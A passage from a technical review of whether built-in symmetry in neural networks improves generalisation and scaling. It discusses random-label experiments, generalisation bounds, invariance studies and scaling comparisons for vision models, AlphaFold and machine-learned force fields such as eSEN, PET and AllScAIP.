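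That comparison also involves other differences, such as batch normalisation, without which Inception's accuracy fell to 82%. In a cleaner comparison from the same paper, Zhang and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-10 labels exactly by kernel regression. With a standard kernel on raw pixels, the test error was 46%. It fell to 17% when they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 randomly selected filters. The filters were untrained, so the improvement came from the network's design. However, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to shift symmetry, and Neyshabur's experiments suggest that locality accounts for most of it.

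The effect of symmetry on training is easier to isolate in theory, where weight sharing can multiply the speed of learning by the number of positions. Mori and Weber also cite experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues (2019), who found that the convolutional constraint helps mainly in the early stages of training. This would make sense if the constraint mainly steered training in a good direction, after which a less constrained network could continue without it.

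### Generalising within an orbit and between orbits

One possible objection to the random-label argument is that an exactly invariant network, unlike an unconstrained one, is guaranteed to label unseen shifted copies of its training images correctly.

An invariant network gives every shifted copy of an image the same label, even when it was trained on random labels. If it has memorised "lorry" for a photograph of a cat, it will call every shifted copy a lorry. If we score each shifted copy against the random label of its original, a network that has memorised the training set gets 100% on shifted training images but still only about 10% on new photographs. Generalising to shifted copies of training images is therefore separate from generalising to new photographs, and an ordinary test measures almost only the latter.

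Symmetry can affect the second only if it combines with some similarity between orbits, such as the parts that different cats share. A network with small shared filters can use this similarity wherever the parts appear, but the similarity would not help if the labels were random. This version of the popular explanation is more plausible, but it relies on locality and the structure of photographs as well as symmetry.

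### Bounds that depend on the trained network

After the random-label experiments, many theorists shifted from bounding the capacity of everything a network could compute to looking for properties of the trained network, such as small weights, that would guarantee a small gap between training and test error. Symmetry can enter such a bound through weight sharing. For example, the bound for convolutional networks in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) includes a weight-size term that counts each shared weight only once, regardless of how many patches the filter is applied to.

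Most of these bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, which means that training and test error are close for every model in some class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two well-known bounds on five-layer dense networks trained on handwritten digits, with the weights updated after every example. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$ with $n$ training examples, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights grew. Ten times as much data thus cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and made the bounds at least 4.8 times larger. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples.

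They then constructed a case where every bound of this kind must fail. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its label, which is 1 or −1, and $D$ coordinates of random noise, with $D$ much larger than $n$. One step of gradient descent gives a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The table shows the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total means a correct answer. It assumes that $D$ is 1,000 times $n$.

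| Input | From the informative part | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | typically within 1 or 2 of zero | almost always positive |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier has memorised the noise, which does no harm on new examples because their noise is unrelated. But it gets every noise-reversed training example wrong, and a dataset of such examples is as probable as the original. A uniform bound must also hold for this classifier on that dataset, where its error is 100% although its test error is close to zero, so the bound can't be much below 100%. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent would find and that have low test error.

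Reversing the sign of the noise changes neither the labels nor the distribution, so it is a symmetry of the data that the classifier lacks. If this symmetry were built in, a linear classifier would have to give the noise zero weight. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that removing these weights leaves a classifier with low test error and a useful bound. So building in a symmetry can make uniform convergence give a useful bound when the symmetry removes everything that the classifier has memorised. Shift symmetry can't do this for photographs, because a shift-invariant network can still memorise details that each training photograph shares with its shifted copies.

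Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer dense network trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, test error fell, but the network misclassified all the training points when they were moved to the other sphere. The proof covers two-sided bounds on the gap, which existing techniques provide. It doesn't rule out that uniform convergence could work with explicit regularisation, or show that it fails for convolutional networks on photographs. But it does mean we can't assume that counting shared weights will lead to a useful bound.

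### Do more invariant networks generalise better?

One can also set the theory aside and ask whether invariance predicts test accuracy in practice. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. For each test image, they compared a network's answer on the original with its answer on a transformed copy. The score was

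$$\text{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if both answers are the same class},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise},\end{cases}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the network's confidence in the two answers. For rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the average score had a correlation of 0.929 with accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images, after a rescaling of accuracy that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In 90 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was above 0.90 on all three test sets. Removing colour instead of rotating the image gave correlations above 0.83 throughout.

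These strong correlations are poor evidence that invariance causes accuracy, because the score rises with confidence as well as invariance. If two networks never change their answers but one is always 95% confident and the other 60%, they score 0.95 and 0.60. When Deng and colleagues used a common measure of the difference between the two outputs, the correlation with accuracy was still strong on the standard images (−0.861, where negative means that more invariant networks are more accurate), but it was only −0.173 on artistic renditions and +0.131 on sketches. They argue that the common measure is misleading when a network's outputs are uncertain. That may be so, but the result still depends on the choice of measure.

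Accuracy could also cause invariance, since a network that classifies both the original and the rotated image correctly must give both the same label. Or the two could have a common cause, such as extra training data. A third of the ImageNet networks had trained on extra data, and these tended to be more accurate and more invariant.

The study is also hard to apply to built-in symmetry, because it didn't measure shifts and most of the invariance it measured was learned. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be rotation-invariant may not follow the trend. A network that always answers "cat" with full confidence would get a perfect invariance score and almost no images right. Changing a network's invariance directly is a better test of whether it improves generalisation. When Michaeli and Soudry changed shift invariance, ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

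### Other explanations

A popular proposal is that training prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025) and Wilson (2025) describe networks as biased towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short computer program can produce them. A random labelling has no short description, so the network memorises it only when no simpler function fits the labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that classical theory proves that a small class of models generalises reliably, but they know of no comparable theorem for a simple individual model. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one adjustable number, yet their signs can match any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen points. Symmetry has the advantage that one can state its assumption about the data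 precisely, test it, and prove that averaging reduces squared error when the assumption holds. The two proposals may also overlap, since one detector used at every position has a shorter description than a separate detector for each.

Another candidate explanation is the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others without any explicit penalty. In a linear model that starts from zero, every update adds a multiple of a training input, so gradient descent ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights. If the only example is the input $(1,1)$ with the answer 2, it finds the weights $(1,1)$, although $(2,0)$ also fits. But small weights don't reliably mean low error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed handwritten digits with a fixed set of filters, the size of the smallest exact solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell from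 1.2% to 0.6%. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that even with random labels, the main directions of variation in the weights align with those in the data, which can help later training on real labels.

The bias of gradient descent also depends on the architecture, so the two are hardly competing explanations. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the three coordinates of a point on a sphere are spread over nine positions, with zeros in between. If each window covers three neighbouring positions, it contains only one of the coordinates, and every update moves a filter along a single line. If each window takes every third position, it can contain all three, and the updates can move the filter in any direction. The data and the amount of weight sharing are the same in both cases, but gradient descent can reach very different sets of solutions.

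Hierarchical structure in the data is a third possibility. Objects consist of parts, and parts of edges, which suits a network that combines small neighbourhoods layer by layer. Suppose a yes-or-no answer depends on 1,024 black or white pixels. An arbitrary rule must specify an answer for each of the $2^{1024}$ possible images. If the rule instead combines pixels in pairs, then pairs of results, and so on, it consists of 1,023 small rules with four answers each, or 4,092 in all. If the small rules within each of the ten levels are also identical, only 40 answers remain. In this example hierarchy accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and weight sharing reduces what is left by a factor of about 100. Liang and colleagues cite a proof by Mao and colleagues (2021) that convolutional networks outperform dense ones on certain hierarchical functions. They note that such results either assume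 that the labels have this structure or rely on explicit regularisation, so the results don't explain why an unregularised network that could memorise its training set learns the hierarchy instead.

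## Does building in symmetry still help with large data and compute?

Built-in symmetry still lowers error in controlled comparisons at fairly large scale. But on some of the largest datasets, networks without it are about as accurate as the best networks with it.

There are two positions on what happens as scale grows. One is that a large dataset and data augmentation teach a network the symmetry anyway, so building it in only saves examples that are no longer scarce. The other is that symmetry makes the error fall faster, so its advantage keeps growing. The difference is easy to state because the test loss of many networks follows a power law in the amount of training computation $C$:

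$$L = F\,C^{-\gamma}.$$

If symmetry only makes $F$ smaller, the equivariant network's loss stays a fixed fraction of the other network's, but if it makes $\gamma$ larger, that fraction keeps shrinking with scale. The kernel theorems for finite groups suggest that symmetry only makes $F$ smaller, because a finite group multiplies the effective number of examples by a constant.

### Images and proteins

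For images, the debate began with vision transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported in 2020 that these networks did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better after pretraining on about 300 million. In 2023, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann found that even dense networks could exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on millions of images. In the same year, though, Smith and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on four billion images and matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute budgets, so convolution was no longer an advantage at that scale but was not a handicap either.

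These comparisons show little about the effect of symmetry itself, because the networks also differ in locality and much else. Michaeli and Soudry's experiment isolates symmetry better. In it, a large improvement in shift symmetry left ordinary ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged.

The best-known case of dropping a built-in symmetry is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 (2021) placed atoms with a module that was equivariant to rotations and shifts. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced it with a diffusion model that works directly on atom coordinates and learns from randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure. Lippmann and Hamprecht quote the developers as saying they found the symmetry unnecessary and left it out "to simplify the machine learning architecture". AlphaFold 3 shows that a program can be very accurate without built-in equivariance, but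 it differs from AlphaFold 2 in too many other ways to show how this change affected performance.

### A gap that widens with compute

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) argue that symmetry matters more as scale grows. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Rotation is an exact symmetry of this task.

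The study trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, using each molecule once, and widened the networks until they filled the memory of a single processor with 40 gigabytes. None of the four depends on the molecule's position or the numbering of its atoms, but they differ in how they handle rotation. The exponents in the table describe how fast the loss falls as the amount of data, number of weights and amount of computation increase.

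| Network | Built-in rotation symmetry | Data | Weights | Computation | Loss left after 10 times more computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | none | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | yes, using vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | yes, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | yes, using finer directional features | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 40% |

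At these rates, halving the loss takes about 130 times as much computation for the basic network and less than 6 times as much for eSEN. The networks' slopes ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of arithmetic operations. This matters because equivariant networks often use processors less efficiently.

They also tried two ways of training the basic network to learn the symmetry. The first was data augmentation, which they tested by training for 100 passes over 1% of the data. The network overfitted without augmentation. With it, the exponent returned to its earlier value of about 0.14, so the gap to eSEN kept growing. The second method added five rotated copies of each molecule to the training loss. Each step then took about six times as much compute, and the compute exponent was again unchanged.

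Symmetry alone can't explain these results. Molecules in this dataset have 27 atoms on average, so describing the shape and orientation of a typical one, ignoring position, takes 78 numbers. Rotation symmetry removes only three of these. Reducing the dimension from 78 to 75 raises the exponent in Tahmasebi and Jegelka's bound by at most 4%, but the fitted data exponent was 26% higher for EGNN than for the basic network and 142% higher for eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out that the rotation group seems too small for such a large effect, and call for a new theory.

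The three equivariant networks have the same rotation symmetry, yet their compute exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, a much bigger difference than the one between EGNN and the basic network. Most of the spread must therefore come from other design features, such as how finely the networks describe directions and how many atoms they combine in one message. The basic network was also a weak baseline. It got worse when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made it deeper, and they left out ordinary transformers because training them was unstable.

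### A gap that stays the same

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, chose two networks that were as alike as possible. One was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections. The task was to predict how solid objects move and collide, given their positions at two moments. The training budgets ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and the fitted laws were

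$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The two exponents agree within their margins of error, so there is no sign of a widening gap. The equivariant network's loss was about half the standard network's throughout. Taken literally, the fitted exponents imply that the standard network's loss was 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest.

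With a scaling exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. But Brehmer and colleagues measured computation as a theoretical count of operations, and they report that two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time. The small operations in the equivariant network left the processors idle some of the time. Most of that network's advantage could therefore disappear in practice, at least until someone writes faster code for it.

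In the same experiment, the standard transformer fell far behind when the training set was small, but data augmentation closed the gap when training lasted for thousands of epochs. Augmentation made no difference when each example was used only once, because every training step already included new positions and orientations.

### Leading force fields in 2026

The widening gap doesn't show up clearly among stronger networks. In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained AllScAIP, an attention-based force field, on 4 million and then 102 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025, the collection Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also used. AllScAIP has no built-in rotation symmetry, but it can take extra inputs, called encodings, that describe angles and distances. The table compares medium-sized versions with eSEN. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt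 per atom, and force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre).

| Network | Energy, 4 million | Force, 4 million | Energy, 102 million | Force, 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 1.32 | 6.78 | 0.84 | 4.76 |
| AllScAIP with encodings | 1.16 | 6.88 | 0.67 | 5.10 |
| AllScAIP without encodings | 1.25 | 7.55 | 0.64 | 5.23 |
| Also without long-range attention | 1.72 | 8.48 | 0.96 | 6.15 |

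With the larger dataset, force error fell by 30% for eSEN and 31% for AllScAIP without encodings, while energy error fell by 36% and 49% respectively. If eSEN's exponent were nearly three times as large, as it was in the comparison with the basic network, its errors should have fallen much more than AllScAIP's. Two dataset sizes are too few to fit a scaling law, and the number of epochs also changed, but these results are good evidence against a general rule that the gap widens.

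The geometric encodings helped with 4 million molecules but made little difference with 102 million. Qu and colleagues conclude that large networks can learn this information from data. They also tested how well AllScAIP had learned rotation symmetry by comparing the forces it predicted for rotated molecules with its predictions for the original molecules, rotated the same way. The score, where 1 means the directions agree perfectly, rose from 0.68 before training to 0.9999 afterwards, the same as an equivariant competitor's.

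However, AllScAIP also differs from eSEN in having long-range attention, which connects every atom to every other. Without this attention, AllScAIP did worse than eSEN on both energy and force, so its advantage in energy seems to come from connecting distant atoms, not from dropping the symmetry.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, report similar success with PET, another attention-based force field without built-in rotation symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925, where 1 is perfect. On a collection of small molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. PET trained for three times as many epochs, but each step took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same.

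A force field can learn locality from data. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a plain transformer only atom types, coordinates and a few overall properties such as charge. In its early layers, attention dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of other force fields usually set a cutoff by hand. With a billion weights, the transformer was competitive with an equivariant network trained with the same amount of computation.

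### What augmentation guarantees

Data augmentation can make the average of many networks exactly symmetric, even though no single network is. Gerken and Kessel proved this in 2024 for infinitely wide networks. Nordenfors and Flinth then proved it without assuming infinite width, under a condition on the architecture and the symmetry group.

Suppose that the training set contains every shifted copy of every image, and let $f_W$ be the dense network that results from training when the first layer starts with weights $W$. As in Li and colleagues' argument about rotations of pixel space, a network that starts with the weights $Wg^{-1}$, where $g$ is a shift, treats the shifted image $gx$ exactly as the original network treats $x$. Shifting the whole training set only rearranges it, so the match survives every step of training. Hence

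$$f_{Wg^{-1}}(gx) = f_W(x).$$

The network's output, averaged over all Gaussian starting weights, is therefore the same for $gx$ as for $x$. This holds throughout training and for every input, including those very different from the training images.

In the smallest example, an image has two pixels and the group swaps them. One linear network has the weights (3, 1) and its mirror image has (1, 3). On the image (1, 0) they output 3 and 1, and on (0, 1) they output 1 and 3. Each network's output changes when the pixels are swapped, but the average of the two outputs is 2 for both images.

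The two networks in the example are untrained, yet their average is already invariant. Full augmentation guarantees only that training preserves this symmetry, so the answers can still be wrong. The guarantee also requires every transformation of every example, which is impossible for continuous rotations. It doesn't cover Perin and Deny's digits, because one class lacked a pose. It also applies only to an average over infinitely many networks. With $N$ networks, the random departure from symmetry shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many networks. Another option is to average a single network's outputs over transformed copies of the test input, as in Adly's experiment.

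A single network without built-in symmetry can still come close to being symmetric. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) rotated the inputs to PET and measured how much its predictions varied. The typical variation was 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces. In Elesedy and Zaidi's decomposition, the square of the total error is the sum of the squares of the symmetric and asymmetric errors, so removing an asymmetric part 31% as large as the total would lower the error by only about 5%. A network with the symmetry built in from the start might still do better.

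PET learned rotational symmetry in stages. For about 20 epochs, all its outputs hardly responded to rotation. Then the predicted forces suddenly began to turn with the molecule. One component of the stress, which describes how a material responds to stretching, took about 200 epochs to behave correctly under rotation.

### Which symmetries a transformer learns easily

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how many transformed copies a small transformer needs to learn different symmetries. The inputs were clouds of points in space. Some came from ModelNet10, a collection of ten kinds of 3D object. Others were artificial shapes that differed in properties, such as the number of holes, that stretching and shearing don't change.

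Single transformations that preserve angles (shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale) were easiest for the transformer. Combinations of these were harder, and groups that include stretching and shearing were hardest, with accuracy remaining lower even with many copies. Santos-Escriche and colleagues attribute this ordering to a special affinity between transformers and angle-preserving transformations. But the harder groups also tend to be larger. Rotations have three dimensions, rotations with shifts have six, adding scale makes seven, and the groups with stretching and shearing have between eight and twelve. A larger group takes more copies to cover, so the ordering may partly reflect size.

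They also trained networks on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. The transformer's invariance extended beyond the training range for all single transformations, although shifts were the hardest. DeepSets, which processes each point separately before adding up the results, did little better than guessing on large shifts. These networks, unlike Perin and Deny's, had trained on the same range of transformations for every class.

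The trained transformers used a different mechanism for each symmetry:

- **Rotation.** Attention compares two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ through a score of the form $x_i^{\mathsf T}Bx_j$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the points' inner product, which rotation doesn't change. The learned matrix need not be exactly of this kind, because attention depends only on differences between scores. In the trained network, the attention weights stayed nearly constant as the object turned.
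- **Shifts.** All the points directed most of their attention to a single landmark point. The layer's output then pointed in roughly the opposite direction to its input, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark's position. Distances from a landmark don't change when everything moves together.
- **Scale.** Normalisation layers divide each point's features by their standard deviation, which cancels any common factor. Each layer also adds its unnormalised input to its output, but the network made the attention output large enough to swamp it.

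These are patterns in the networks' internal activity, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues say that the mechanisms' causal role still needs testing. The networks were also very small, with two attention layers, so larger ones may work differently.

### Why the comparisons disagree

One reason the results disagree is that the networks without built-in symmetry differ in strength. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic network that didn't benefit from depth, while PET and AllScAIP are among the best force fields of any kind. This difference may well explain more of the disagreement than symmetry does.

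The size of the symmetry group also matters. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a force field would have to be trained on to learn each symmetry, assuming its predictions can change noticeably over a distance of 0.1 ångströms.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotations, atoms up to 4 ångströms away | about 20,000 |
| Shifts in a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
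| Reordering 30 neighbours | $30! \approx 2.7\times10^{32}$ |

This explains why nearly all force fields build in symmetry under reordering, including those that learn rotational symmetry. But the number of copies for rotations is probably too low. It counts the places on a sphere where one distant atom can end up, but the other atoms can still turn around the line to that atom. Including these turns multiplies the count by about 250, to 5 million, which is more than for shifts. The number of copies therefore can't be the only reason designers build in shift symmetry and not rotational symmetry. Shift symmetry also takes almost no extra work to build in, since a network that uses only the atoms' positions relative to each other has it automatically.

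Building in rotation symmetry takes more compute. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with features of increasing *angular order*, where higher orders capture finer variation with direction. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that the compute needed to combine these features grows as the sixth power of the highest order in the simplest method, and as the third power in better ones. Doubling the highest order therefore multiplies the compute by 64 or by 8.

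Leaving out high angular orders saves computation but can make the network unable to detect some structures. Suppose four neighbours lie around an atom at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In two dimensions, a feature of order $k$ adds up $\cos k\theta$ over the neighbours' angles $\theta$. The sum is zero for orders 1, 2 and 3, but not for order 4. A network limited to order 3 can't recover the missing information by multiplying these features together, because they are all zero. Abbott and colleagues found this problem in a real equivariant network on slightly distorted gold crystals. The amount of computation PET needs doesn't depend on angular order, and on properties such as molecular polarisability it matched or beat the published reference models with less computation.

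A third difference is how exact the symmetry is. The laws that govern molecules and colliding objects don't depend on direction, so building in rotation symmetry adds no error floor. In photographs, most symmetries hold only roughly, and a less constrained network can overtake a more constrained one given enough data, as in the straight-line example with a small slope. Built-in symmetry could stop helping with photographs at a scale where it still helps with molecules.

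Some applications also need the output to be exactly symmetric. Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax nearly 257,000 crystal structures to low-energy arrangements. Software detected the original crystal symmetry in only 70% of the results at the usual strict tolerance, and in 88% at a looser one. In one form of titanium that is symmetric but unstable, small errors pushed the atoms towards a different crystal structure, whereas an exactly equivariant force field would have left them in place.

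Networks with built-in symmetry can be harder to train. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that equivariant networks often need careful tuning and have less standardised training recipes. This fits Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues' finding that relaxing the symmetry constraint during training can help.

A model with a steeper scaling law can still have a higher error at small scales. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fitted laws for GemNet-OC and eSEN are $0.488\,C^{-0.255}$ and $0.703\,C^{-0.403}$, with $C$ in units of $10^{15}$ operations. The curves cross at about 12 units, so GemNet-OC is better below that budget and eSEN is better above it. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe experiments with a similar pattern. Models with built-in equivariance improved faster with more data, but models trained with augmentation were more accurate when data were scarce. This is the opposite of the usual advice to build in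 symmetry for small datasets and let large networks learn it.
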